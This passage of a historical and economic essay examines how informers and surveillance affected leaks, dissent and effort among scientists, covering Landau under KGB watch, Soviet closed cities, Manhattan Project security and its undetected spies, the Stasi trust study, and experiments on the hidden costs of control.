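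Landau may have exaggerated his reluctance to friends because the work embarrassed him. But both accounts can be true. He probably did the set work well while withholding initiative. In 1952 he spoke of staying out of the centre of the project, and he did not suggest doing the sums badly. Other physicists could check his calculations, and a wrong one might have sent him back to prison, but nobody could check whether he had kept an idea to himself. The KGB noted that many experts thought him capable of new discoveries, but it could not tell how many he would have made for the bomb if he had wanted to.

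After Stalin died in March 1953, Landau withdrew from secret work. In March 1955 Avraamy Zavenyagin, who ran the nuclear programme, summoned him and the physicist Vitaly Ginzburg to discuss secret projects. On the way, Landau warned Ginzburg not to request him for the work. At the meeting he politely declined to take part, agreeing only to discuss such matters from time to time. Afterwards he told an acquaintance that there would of course be no discussions. The acquaintance was an agent, and the KGB had his report by 9 April.

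### What the state did with the information

Nothing in the summary suggests that anyone planned to arrest Landau, and he went on running his department. In 1958 he did lose a part-time post at Laboratory No. 3, a secret reactor institute where he had led the theorists in 1946. *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012) records that he had continued to visit every week. Ioffe explains that he lost the post because the authorities had banned second jobs, and that Yakov Zeldovich, a leading bomb designer, lost his at the same time.

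The information mattered more for foreign travel, which takes up a large part of the summary and was probably the reason Kirillin asked for it. One of the people closest to Landau said in 1957 that it would be unwise to let him go abroad, because nobody could guarantee that he would return. This person thought Landau was not much attached to his family, even his son. Relatives left at home helped ensure that Soviet travellers came back, and an informer could judge that attachment better than someone listening through a microphone. Landau had spent more than a year in Western Europe as a young man but never went back after the 1930s. The report can't have been what first kept him from travelling, since Lifshitz was already complaining in October 1956 that the two of them were not allowed out.

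Soviet leaders could ban a scientist from travelling without proof of disloyalty. In recollections printed as Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals*, Nikita Khrushchev says he refused to let the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa travel abroad because he feared Kapitsa might "drop a few words" to friends in the West. The Soviet Union still had few atomic weapons and wanted to keep that secret.

Such bans harmed research. In 1967 the physicist Robert Marshak invited Ioffe to speak at a conference in Rochester, New York. The authorities refused permission at the last moment, and a colleague, Vladimir Gribov, agreed to give the talk instead. Gribov left out a part he disliked. According to Ioffe, the result in that part therefore remained less known in the West, where Marshak and two co-authors later did similar work.

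### Informers in the sharashkas

Unlike Landau, who went home in the evening, the prisoners of a sharashka slept, ate and worked with people who might report them. Russian law still protects the identities of secret police informers, so nobody can reconstruct their network as Harrison and Hornsby did for Lithuania. Most of what is known therefore comes from former prisoners.

The best-known scene comes from Solzhenitsyn's novel *In the First Circle*, based on Marfino, a sharashka in Moscow that developed secret telephones. A young prisoner agrees to inform and then tells his friends. He has learned that the security officer pays informers by postal order, 150 rubles less three for postage. On the day the money arrives, the prisoners gather to see who collects 147 rubles, then expose and mock the informers. The novel is not evidence that this happened at Marfino, though something like it may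 have. It is at least plausible that prisoners in a sharashka would only ridicule and avoid informers. In the camps that Heinzen studied, prisoners killed suspected informers, but a sharashka prisoner who did so would have risked going back to hard labour.

The memoirs reveal more about effort. Leonid Kerber, an engineer in Andrei Tupolev's prison design bureau, describes men who linked their freedom to the aircraft they were designing. They had good reason to, since the police freed the designer Vladimir Petlyakov in 1940, after his group's aircraft had flown, and Tupolev in 1941. The police hardly needed informers to find out whether an aircraft flew. The historian Asif Siddiqi has used archives to trace similar releases among rocket engineers, including Sergei Korolev's in 1944.

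At Marfino, Lev Kopelev, a scholar of languages, helped the police identify a man from a recording of his telephone calls to the American embassy. Kopelev was still a convinced communist, and his memoirs show that he considered the caller a traitor and found the task of identifying him fascinating. Other prisoners apparently felt differently. In Solzhenitsyn's novel, one character refuses to design a hidden camera, and another solves the central problem of a telephone scrambler, burns the drawings and bargains over his release.

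In July 1967, according to a memorandum in the Bukovsky Archive, the KGB reported that the biologist Zhores Medvedev was circulating a typescript of the novel in Obninsk, a town built around a nuclear institute.

### Surveillance at Arzamas-16

Informers were one part of a much larger security system at Arzamas-16, which Bukharin describes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, recalled that "Beria's people were everywhere". Double fences surrounded 232 square kilometres of town and forest, and more fences surrounded the laboratories inside. In 1947 Stalin assigned 1,400 guards to the site and ordered the security ministry to step up its secret work there. New staff needed a police check and a recommendation from someone already in the programme, and they promised in writing not to name even the nearby rivers. Censors read all their letters,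 and staff could not telephone friends outside. At first residents could leave only on business or, in rare cases, for medical or family reasons. When the rules relaxed in the 1950s, those who spent their holidays inside the closed cities received a bonus of half a month's salary.

The authorities also limited what each person knew. At the plutonium plant in Ozersk, another closed city, the head of the purification shop sent off boxes of plutonium paste without knowing how much plutonium they held. When Andrei Sakharov, later the main designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, visited Arzamas-16 in 1949, Zeldovich advised him that the less he knew about what did not concern him, the better. These limits reduced what any one person could leak, but they also made colleagues less useful as a check on effort, because they couldn't judge whether the man in the next laboratory was working as well as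 he could.

The system kept many secrets. By 1965 American intelligence had identified Arzamas-16 and all the plants producing fissile material, largely from overhead photographs, but knew little about what went on inside them. It missed the Soviet switch to centrifuges for enriching uranium. In 1964, the year the Soviet Union finished a full industrial centrifuge plant, American analysts thought significant production by that method was unlikely. Bukharin quotes a participant who complained bitterly that secrecy had also prevented the Soviet Union from patenting its centrifuge abroad.

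In the cases Bukharin describes, the KGB caught people passing on secrets by watching foreigners. In 1961 it found Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel who had given the West information on nuclear matters, by following British and Canadian diplomats. In 1967 it reported catching a technician from a nuclear installation while watching suspected foreign intelligence officers. Informers may have deterred others from passing on secrets, or reported suspicions that do not appear in these accounts.

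Open disagreement was rare at Arzamas-16, but the authorities could tolerate it in someone they needed. Sakharov recalls in his memoirs that a visiting commission asked leading scientists about genetics, which official doctrine then rejected. He said he thought genetics was sound, and nothing happened to him. His colleague Lev Altshuler gave the same answer and nearly lost his post, until Sakharov and another physicist appealed to Zavenyagin.

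Sakharov worked hard on the bomb for years because he believed the country needed it, and he became an open critic only later. Informers at Arzamas-16 could report his opinions but could not keep him from changing them. The authorities barred him from secret work in 1968, after one of his essays appeared abroad. By January 1971 he was on a list of "anti-social elements" in a memorandum by the KGB chairman Yuri Andropov, published by the Sakharov Center as *Приложение 2.1* (*Appendix 2.1*).

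### The German specialists

The Soviet Union also brought German and Austrian scientists into its nuclear programme after the war. Some had volunteered, often to escape hunger, while others were prisoners of war or deportees. They had little reason to feel loyal to the Soviet state, and most expected to go home eventually.

American and British intelligence officers interviewed many of the Germans on their return in 1954 and 1955. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) presents three of the resulting reports. The Germans said that interior ministry guards watched them constantly, which irritated them, and that they had always been trying to get home. According to The Moscow Times' *In Stalin's Bomb Laboratory, Dreams of Preservation*, their servants at Sukhumi on the Black Sea were also police informers.

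The German scientists nevertheless did useful work. From interviews with those who had returned, the CIA concluded that Germans at the Elektrostal plant had probably sped up the production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months in 1946. The returnees had an interest in making their contribution look important, and Oleynikov points out in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000) that Americans in the 1950s were inclined to believe that Russians depended on captured Germans. But Oleynikov, who worked at a Russian nuclear weapons centre, also thinks the Germans helped. The Moscow Times' *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Soviets could have built the bomb without them but got there faster with their help. Stalin gave several of them state prizes.

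The police were worse at managing laboratories than at guarding them. The interior ministry at first ran the institute at Obninsk, where a group of Germans worked on reactors. According to the CIA report that Burr summarises, the institute missed its targets for one type of reactor and directed its German staff inefficiently. In 1950 the agency in charge of the atomic project took over the institute.

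The Soviet authorities expected the Germans to talk once they got home, so they kept them away from weapons design. They also moved the Germans to routine work for two years or more before releasing them, so that their knowledge would be out of date. This only partly succeeded. Bukharin writes that the Germans gave the West much of its first information on the programme's sites, leading figures and technical direction. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe patented a centrifuge design in the West, and the Soviets decided not to object because a complaint would have revealed that they were using it.

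Heinz Barwich, who had won a Stalin Prize for his work on uranium enrichment, kept quiet for longer. At a dinner in Amsterdam in 1957, American experts tried to get him to talk, and he told them he had promised the Soviets secrecy. He defected in 1964. The East German authorities later found that he had been in touch with the CIA by 1962, the year he became deputy director of an international nuclear institute near Moscow.

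### Why they complied

On the three outcomes, the cases compare as follows:

| Case | Leaks | Dissent | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau after 1939 | One known, about who had worked on the bombs | Constant in private, none known in public | Good on set tasks, but he avoided new ones |
| Sharashkas | Little evidence, and prisoners had few outside contacts | Private talk and probably some refusals | High where freedom depended on results |
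| Arzamas-16 | Few known | Rare, and sometimes tolerated | High |
| German specialists | Few known before they went home, many afterwards | Open wish to leave | Considerable |

Fear of arrest had the clearest effect on Landau. He did weapons work while Stalin was alive and got out of it afterwards, although the KGB was still listening to him at least as closely. If surveillance alone had kept him working, he would probably have continued. The comparison is imperfect because by 1955 the Soviet Union had tested both kinds of bomb and needed him less, and the KGB connected his withdrawal with his hope of travelling abroad. Still, he seems to have feared what Stalin's police might do with a report more than being reported on.

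Fear explains less about the closed cities. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, residents of Ozersk voted in 1989 and 1999 to keep their city closed, and half of its nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened. By then, nobody was threatening them with a labour camp. They valued their privileges and felt proud that the state trusted them, though people who disliked living there may have left before the polls.

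The effects of privilege and patriotism are hard to separate in these cities, because most residents had both. Altshuler remembered very large salaries and families that lacked nothing, and an Ozersk resident recalled breathing "the air of freedom" behind the barbed wire. Bukharin thinks that secrecy depended largely on fear of punishment, and that genuine patriotism reinforced it. According to The Independent, Khariton's father died in one of Stalin's camps. That gave Khariton more reason than most to hate the system, yet he led the scientific work at Arzamas-16 for decades. The Germans show that good work did not require patriotism. They could hope that useful results would help them go home, as the sharashka prisoners could hope that such results would help free them.

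Interest in what they were doing helped keep Kopelev and Sakharov working, but a physicist who loved physics might also resent a weapons project for taking up his time, as Landau did. In 1950 Laboratory No. 3 received an order to design, within a few weeks, a reactor for making tritium, a hydrogen bomb material. *Landau's Theoretical Minimum, Landau's Seminar, ITEP in the Beginning of the 1950's* records that during this rush the staff were allowed to do science from 8 p.m.

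Informers probably had the most effect on what scientists said outside their own circle and where they were allowed to go. Their reports had less influence on how the state treated people with rare skills, because punishing them would have deprived it of their work. In 1937 the police had disregarded that loss at Kharkov, and Soviet physics lost Shubnikov. Twenty years later they had far better evidence of Landau's opinions than they ever had of Shubnikov's, but they let Landau keep working.

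## The Manhattan Project, where the undetected spies are now known

Nobody knows how many spies the KGB's informers missed at Arzamas-16. The Manhattan Project also used informers, although most of its researchers worked willingly. Decrypted Soviet messages, confessions and KGB files have since exposed many of the spies its security officers missed.

According to the Manhattan Project's internal history, its officers had detected some attempts at espionage, but prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) dates this passage to 1944. *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014), a repost of a New York Times article, dates the army's secret report on the project's security to December 1945. If the later date is right, the officers' assessment was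 a worse mistake, because people at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had by then been passing secrets to the Soviet Union for about a year.

### How the army watched its staff

The army's official history, reprinted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, describes the system. In 1943, when suspected espionage seemed to be increasing, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, placed undercover agents in offices, laboratories and plants. They set up listening posts and searched the records of people under suspicion. Surveillance squads followed suspects outside with hidden recorders and telephoto lenses. The agents posed as painters, electricians and gamblers, and Aftergood quotes a report that one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. Officers also censored the mail at Los Alamos from late 1943.

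Ordinary employees informed on each other too. Ray Smith, historian of the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tells of a man who stood up at a club meeting after the war and described what he had been required to do. He had to write any talk he overheard about the project on a card, with the speaker's name and the place, and post it to the "ACME Finance Company". If he had heard nothing, he had to send a blank card at the end of the week. When he asked whether anyone else had done the same, about half the people in the room raised their hands.

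The blank card made it harder for informers to protect people. The KGB's reluctant informers in Lithuania could protect someone by missing a meeting, but an Oak Ridge worker who wanted to protect a colleague had to send a false report. But the cards could only expose people who talked about the project, and a spy had no reason to do that at work.

Groves relied even more on compartmentalization, the rule that people should know only what they needed for their jobs. Smith estimates that of more than 22,000 people at Y-12, only about 100 chemists knew they were working with uranium.

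The system produced many cases. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, gives totals from the declassified project history: more than 1,000 investigations of subversion, over 1,500 leaks, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

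The sabotage investigations also found little. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, nobody established a single case of sabotage by enemy agents. When the first big magnets at Oak Ridge failed, engineers found rust and dirt in the cooling system. Somebody did drive nails through vital electric cables at another plant there. The evidence pointed to disgruntled employees, but investigators never found out who did it.

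### Four spies at Los Alamos

Historians now know of at least four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, and the security officers identified none of them during the war. The official history dates the discovery of spying there to late summer 1945, but investigators did not identify the first of the four until 1949.

| Spy | Work at Los Alamos | What led investigators to him | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist in the British team | Decrypted Soviet cables, 1949 | Confessed in 1950 and received 14 years in prison |
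| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist on the plutonium bomb | Decrypted cables, early 1950s | Admitted nothing under questioning, and the FBI dropped the case |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Confessions by others, 1950 | Confessed and received 15 years |
| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician | An informer in the Communist Party, 1954–55 | Had already fled to the Soviet bloc |

The cables came from Venona, a secret American and British effort to break Soviet codes. Some described meetings between a spy and his courier, Harry Gold. *Klaus Fuchs*, an account by the British security service MI5, explains that investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had recruited Fuchs to work on the bomb. From July 1949 MI5 opened Fuchs's mail and tapped his telephone, but found nothing incriminating. It also could not reveal Venona in court, so it needed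 a confession. An interrogator, William Skardon, spent months gaining Fuchs's confidence. Fuchs denied everything at first, then confessed in January 1950.

Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 to work at Harwell, the country's atomic research centre, where the security officer became suspicious of him. According to *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947. He had stopped meeting his Soviet contacts during that time, so MI5 was watching the right man but saw no evidence of spying.

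OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history, describes what followed Fuchs's confession. Fuchs led the FBI to Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass, who named his wife Ruth and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Julius and his wife Ethel named nobody, and the United States executed them in 1953. The decrypted cables confirmed much of this chain, but it did not lead to Hall. He refused to confess, and the government would not expose Venona to convict him. The public learned about him only in 1995.

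Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass worked at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing that the others were spies. They had therefore not agreed to protect one another, and none of them could have betrayed the other two to save himself.

The FBI found Seborer through an informer far from Los Alamos. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reconstructs the case from FBI files. Jack Childs, an American communist, secretly worked for the FBI. In late 1954 Isidore Needleman, a communist lawyer who had been the go-between for Seborer and the Soviets, began asking Childs to help get news of some friends in Moscow. Needleman explained himself a little at a time, often angrily. A year later he wrote Seborer's name on a piece of paper, noted beside it that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", and burned the paper. A microphone in Needleman's office had already confirmed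 Childs's account of an earlier conversation between them.

Seborer had left the United States in 1951. The FBI kept its enquiries small because too many questions might have exposed Childs, whom it valued more than a prosecution. A 1947 KGB message, made public in 2009, describes a Los Alamos source codenamed "Godsend", and the details fit Seborer.

Childs succeeded because Needleman needed his help and had to tell him why. An informer who only worked alongside a spy would have had much less evidence. According to *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021), the director of the first atomic bomb test asked for Seborer back because he was "extremely valuable" to the work. Carr and McGehee also write that Fuchs played a major role in developing the implosion bomb, the design used in that test. Both men gave the project full effort while giving away its results, so good work was not evidence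 of loyalty.

### Whom the watchers suspected instead

In 1943 army counterintelligence spent much effort investigating J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. He had given money to communist-backed causes, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law had been communists. In June Boris Pash, the officer investigating him, reported that he might still have ties to the Communist Party. Pash proposed giving him two bodyguards who would also watch him. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Neither OSTI nor Klehr and Haynes count Oppenheimer among the spies.

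Pash had come to Oppenheimer through an investigation of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, where Oppenheimer knew several of the suspects. In February 1943 counterintelligence agents learned that the Soviets were getting information from the laboratory. They concluded that communists working there were passing it to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice-consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the army drafted those it could into harmless posts where it could observe them. In 1944 the laboratory discharged another scientist for passing information to Soviet officials.

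The army also caught Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the project's Chicago laboratory. According to *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023), a tip in 1944 that he was a communist led investigators to watch him. They saw him meet Arthur Adams, a Soviet intelligence officer. Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the army called him up and sent him to a base near the Arctic Circle. Before he left, an undercover investigator sat beside him on a flight and listened to him praise the Soviet system. Another searched his luggage on the way north and found seven pages of secret notes.

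This was good detective work, but it came late. Hiskey had told a communist friend about the bomb in March 1942. By June 1944 Adams had sent Moscow about 1,000 pages on film, which he said came from "a highly qualified specialist", presumably Hiskey. The army didn't prosecute Hiskey, because a trial would have drawn attention to the project.

The security officers were right to look for communist ties, since all four Los Alamos spies had them. Fuchs, for example, had joined the German Communist Party, and Greenglass, according to the Nuclear Museum, joined the Young Communist League in early 1943, more than a year before the army assigned him to the project. But many American physicists had belonged to the party before the war, and few of them became spies. Loyalty investigators who looked into Seborer several years later found communist connections but no hint of espionage. The army also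 knowingly hired people with such connections because it was short of scientists and Groves put speed first.

Fuchs's colleagues might not have caught him even by watching him more closely. He had lodged with the Peierls family in Birmingham, which put Peierls about as close to him as an informer could get, and Peierls had vouched for him when MI5 had doubts about his clearance.

The same security system kept the project secret from Germany and Japan. OSTI finds that neither country had a spy inside the project, although both had heard rumours. The Soviet Union put far more resources into spying on the United States, but it also had sympathisers there, most of whom volunteered for ideological reasons. This suggests that secrecy depended more on what the staff believed than on how closely the army watched them. The project's own history, as quoted by FAS, similarly attributes the staff's silence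 to "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and the wish to surprise the enemy.

### Why most reports would be wrong

Spies are rare, and this makes trouble for even a good network of informers. Take an invented laboratory of 1,000 researchers, five of whom are disloyal. Its informers report 80% of the disloyal researchers and only 2% of the loyal ones. They therefore name four of the five disloyal researchers, but also about 20 of the 995 loyal ones:

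share of reports that are right = (0.80 × 5) / (0.80 × 5 + 0.02 × 995) = 4 / 23.9 ≈ 0.17

Only about one report in six is correct. If the laboratory dismisses everyone its informers name, it loses 20 loyal researchers and still employs one spy.

A second set of informers can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first set's. Suppose the second set is just as good as the first and checks these 24 people. It will confirm about three of the four spies and probably none or one of the loyal researchers, so nearly nine in ten of the people named twice will be disloyal. But if both sets distrust the same kind of person, such as anyone who once went to a communist meeting, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second set will add little.

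The example probably overestimates how often informers catch spies. If the watchers at Los Alamos had an 80% chance of catching each spy, independently of the others, they would have missed all four only about once in 600 times (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). With a 50% chance, they would have missed all four once in 16 times. If the informers in the invented laboratory report one spy in five, they produce one true report and about 20 false ones.

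We can't work out the same share for the whole Manhattan Project. It had about 100 suspected cases of espionage, but nobody knows how many were genuine, and several sources codenamed in Soviet messages remain unidentified. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was.

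### What the watching cost

Some of the people who lost their jobs had probably done nothing. In August 1943 Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend had acted as a go-between for people at the Radiation Laboratory and the Soviets. He refused to name the friend, Haakon Chevalier, until Groves ordered him to. Chevalier taught Romance languages at Berkeley, and the university soon dismissed him. The army's historians think it unlikely that he passed on any secrets. Oppenheimer had volunteered the first report, which led to more questioning for him and ended his friend's career. Anyone who knew of this would have had good reason to keep a vague suspicion private.

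Compartmentalization caused the most complaints. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying that the security policy depressed him and that working under it was like having "three hands tied behind your back". Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier if scientists had been free to pool their knowledge. Groves, however, believed the rule made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. The physicist James Franck conceded that the army had to be strict but thought secrecy had wasted talent and time.

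Szilard was a determined critic, so his figure may be too high. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. If both estimates are roughly right, secrecy delayed the Americans by about as much time as spying saved the Soviets.

Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo in which Oppenheimer tried to find a compromise at Los Alamos between the free exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's rules. More exchange presumably helped the spies as well as the work. The remaining limits reduced what Seborer could give away, since he saw only part of the project, but they did little to restrict Fuchs, who needed to know a great deal about the implosion bomb to help design it.

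In Britain, much of the damage to trust came after the war. In July 1946 Guy Liddell, MI5's deputy director general, wrote in his diary that it would be necessary to place informers in every laboratory doing atomic work, to learn how young scientists lived and what they thought about politics. By May 1948 Harwell had dismissed three junior researchers over communist connections, while Fuchs kept his post. After his arrest, MI5 intercepted the communications of several other atomic scientists to see how they reacted. Kassimeris and Price argue that the case damaged the careers and reputations of several of his colleagues. Peierls's wife, Genia, foresaw this in a letter to Fuchs in prison, telling him that scientists' own friends, as well as officials, would now suspect them, "because if you could, why not they".

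## Statistical studies and experiments on trust, effort and informing

Letters like Genia Peierls's can record a fear that trust will suffer, but they can't show how much trust a whole society lost or whether it would have lost it anyway. Economists have tried to measure informers' effect on trust in East Germany, where the density of informers varied considerably from place to place.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared people from counties with many Stasi informers to people from counties with few. After reunification in 1990, those from the heavily watched counties trusted other people and institutions less. They also earned less, spent more time unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. The August 2019 working paper gives the method and figures in full.

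### Counting informers by county

Protesters occupied Stasi offices in late 1989 before the staff could destroy all the files, and archivists have since pieced together many shredded documents. The economists could use these records to count informers in about 92% of counties for at least one year of the 1980s. They counted only operative informers, who did the spying, not those who provided logistics. On average, 0.38% of a county's residents were operative informers, or about one in 260. The share ranged from 0.12% to 1.03%, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.14 percentage points.

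The economists tracked the residents through a long-running household survey that first included East Germans in June 1990. They assigned each respondent to the county where he or she had lived in 1989, regardless of later moves, and followed respondents until 2010. In 2003 and 2008, interviewers asked about trust in strangers.

In a simple comparison of counties, people from those with more informers trusted strangers slightly more. The informers probably didn't cause this. Lichter and colleagues suspect that the Stasi recruited more heavily where people were already more trusting and the economy had more potential, which would hide any damage the informers did.

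Little is known about how the Stasi decided where to recruit. In the August 2016 version of the study, a county's population explained much more of the difference between counties than the strength of its opposition, as measured by the uprising of June 1953. Counties with fewer residents had more informers per resident.

### Neighbours on either side of a border

East Germany's 15 districts carried out policy made by the central government, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border therefore had the same laws but came under different Stasi district offices.

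The economists compared such neighbouring counties. They found no significant difference in religion, voting, unemployment or self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s between the county that later had more informers and its neighbour.

One problem remained. A county's own Stasi officers might have recruited more people because of something happening locally, and that could also have affected trust. The economists dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, which is a quantity that affects the number of informers but has no other way of affecting the outcome. They chose the average density of informers in the *other* counties of the same district. If the district chief was zealous, every county in the district tended to have more informers, including those where nothing unusual was going on. Because the average leaves out the county in question, that county's own troubles cannot raise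 it. The estimate is then a ratio:

effect of informers on trust = (change in trust per unit of the district average) / (change in the county's informers per unit of the district average)

The method works only if nothing else that matters changes at the district border. That is plausible, because districts could not make laws and ceased to exist after reunification. But a district with a zealous Stasi chief may also have had zealous party officials, who could have affected people's lives in other ways. To check for this, the economists adjusted for how many members of the local elite belonged to the ruling party, and the results hardly changed.

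Neighbouring counties in different districts differed in informer density by 0.149 percentage points on average, only slightly more than the 0.121 between neighbours in the same district. The instrument passes the usual statistical test of strength for every outcome, but only narrowly for trust.

### How large the effects were

The table shows the difference in each outcome associated with an increase of one standard deviation in informer density. The first five outcomes are measured in standard deviations of the survey answers.

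| Outcome | Simple comparison of all counties | Border comparison with the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | +0.07 | −0.10 |
| Reciprocal behaviour | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| Intention to vote | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Political interest | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| Political engagement | +0.05 | −0.18 |
| Share of time unemployed | +0.5 percentage points | +1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | No difference | −1.6 percentage points |
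| Monthly income of those in work | About −4% | About −5%, or €84 |

The effect on trust is fairly small for any one person, but remarkably, the economists could still detect it more than a decade after the Stasi had gone. The result for self-employment is the least certain, since it falls just short of statistical significance in two of the stricter tests. The unemployment figure amounts to about five days a year. The research institute ZEW's press release, *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, gives five days a month, which seems to be a mistake.

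The timing fits a loss of trust that later harmed the economy. In the heavily watched counties, turnout was already lower in the 1990 elections, and political interest and engagement were lower in 1990–92, but the differences in income and unemployment became clear only in the mid-1990s. Lichter and colleagues infer that people lost trust while they lived under surveillance, not only after they learned how many informers there had been. The effects were smaller among the respondents' children.

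Education seems to account for about half of the lost income. People from counties with one standard deviation more informers had 0.28 fewer years of schooling. The Stasi kept some critics out of university, but that can't fully explain the gap, because the effect was at least as strong among people young enough to resume studying after 1990. The economists think people who trust less also invest less in their own education.

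The direct test of this chain from trust to income is weaker, and the economists admit that it is less rigorous than the rest of their work. When they held trust and political engagement constant, the effect on schooling almost vanished, but the effect on income fell only from 0.057 to 0.042 on a logarithmic scale. About three quarters of the income effect therefore remained, although it was no longer statistically significant.

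They also estimate that the Stasi could account for up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany. This is a long extrapolation, because it assumes a county with no informers, 2.84 standard deviations below the average, while the neighbouring counties they compared differed by only about one standard deviation. Siegloch himself, in ZEW's release, warns against blaming the gap on the Stasi alone and names the agency that wound up East German state firms as another likely cause.

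### The missing patents

*The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), the first version of the study, also examined invention. It used a different method for this, comparing each county's patent record before the Second World War with its record after reunification. In the first years after 1990, heavily watched counties registered as many patents as one would expect, but they began to fall behind in 1997. By 2005, a county with one standard deviation fewer informers would have had about 2.4 more patents per 100,000 inhabitants, an increase of roughly 20%.

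The patent result then dropped out of the study. The 2016 version applied the same before-and-after method to self-employment, unemployment and population, but no longer listed patents among its outcomes. By 2019 the economists had switched to the border comparison of survey respondents, and the summary of the journal article does not mention patents either. They may have preferred outcomes they could measure with the better method, but that doesn't explain why patents disappeared before the method changed.

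The seven-year delay also makes the result hard to interpret. If informers had taught researchers to keep ideas to themselves, patents should probably have been lower from the start, unless the upheaval of reunification hid the difference. Emigration might explain the delay. A second wave of departures from East Germany began in 1998 and included many young and educated people, and the 2015 version found that heavily watched counties lost more of their population. Some inventors may therefore have moved west. But in the 2019 version, individuals from heavily watched counties were no more likely than others to leave home, so this explanation is uncertain too. The patent result is the only one in the study that concerns research, and it is too uncertain to rely on.

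Two earlier groups of researchers had also linked informers to lower social capital or to differences in personality, but they treated the number of informers as if it were random. That is a serious weakness, given how much the results change between the two columns of the table. Lichter and colleagues have deposited their replication files, so others can check the border comparison. It needs an independent check because the successive versions come from the same three economists and largely the same data.

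### Why a county is not a laboratory

The figures in the table, even if they are all correct, describe the average resident of a county. Suppose a county has 50,000 workers, 300 of whom are researchers in a closely watched institute. If surveillance cut the researchers' output and pay by 10%, average pay in the county would fall by 0.06%, which no survey could detect. Trust could also fall considerably across a county while its one research institute carried on as before.

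Some of the most informative places to study would be the seven strategic companies and universities where the Stasi had on-site offices, including the optics manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena. The economists added the informers from these offices to the county totals, but then adjusted for the presence of an office because such counties were unusual in other ways. This adjustment was sensible for their purpose, but it means the results come mostly from ordinary counties.

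The interviewers asked about trust in strangers, but a physicist can distrust strangers and still trust the colleague at the next desk, or the other way round. None of the outcomes measures whether people worked as well as they could while the Stasi was watching. Lower pay in the market economy of the 1990s is only a very indirect measure of that.

### Does control make people work less?

Experimenters can measure effort more directly by paying volunteers to play a game. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld paired a "principal", who acts as an employer, with an "agent", who acts as a worker. In the best-known version, the agent starts with 120 units of money and decides how many to give the principal. The principal receives two units for each one given, so giving represents effort, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the worker. Before the agent decides,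 the principal can leave the choice free or require a transfer of at least 10 units.

Falk and Kosfeld found that agents gave less on average when the principal controlled them. If all agents were purely selfish, control would always benefit the principal, because they would give exactly 10 when controlled and nothing when free. Control did stop selfish agents from giving nothing, but more generous agents gave less than they otherwise would have, apparently because they felt mistrusted.

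Whether a principal gains by setting a minimum contribution depends on the mix of agents. Suppose that, left free to choose, four out of ten agents would give nothing and six would give 30 each, for a total of 180. With a minimum of 10, the first four give 40 between them, so the principal loses only if the other six cut their gifts to below about 23 each (40 + 6 × 23.3 ≈ 180). The principal is more likely to gain if more of the agents are selfish or the generous ones are less easily offended.

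Later experiments suggest that control usually does no harm overall. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) repeated the version with a minimum of 10 and again saw generous agents hold back, but they subtitled their paper "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four more repetitions with 476 participants, using the same minimum and a lower one. They largely confirmed the hidden cost, which is that some people resent control and give less, but it was usually too small to cancel out the gain from control. An employer should therefore not count on getting more by dropping control.

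The resentment may be stronger in a close team. In *Team Building and Hidden Costs of Control*, Riener and Wiederhold (2016) first had some participants play a coordination game together while others worked alone. Those who had played together always put in more effort afterwards, but control also reduced their effort more. A research group that has worked together for years is probably more like these participants than like strangers, so control may reduce its effort more too.

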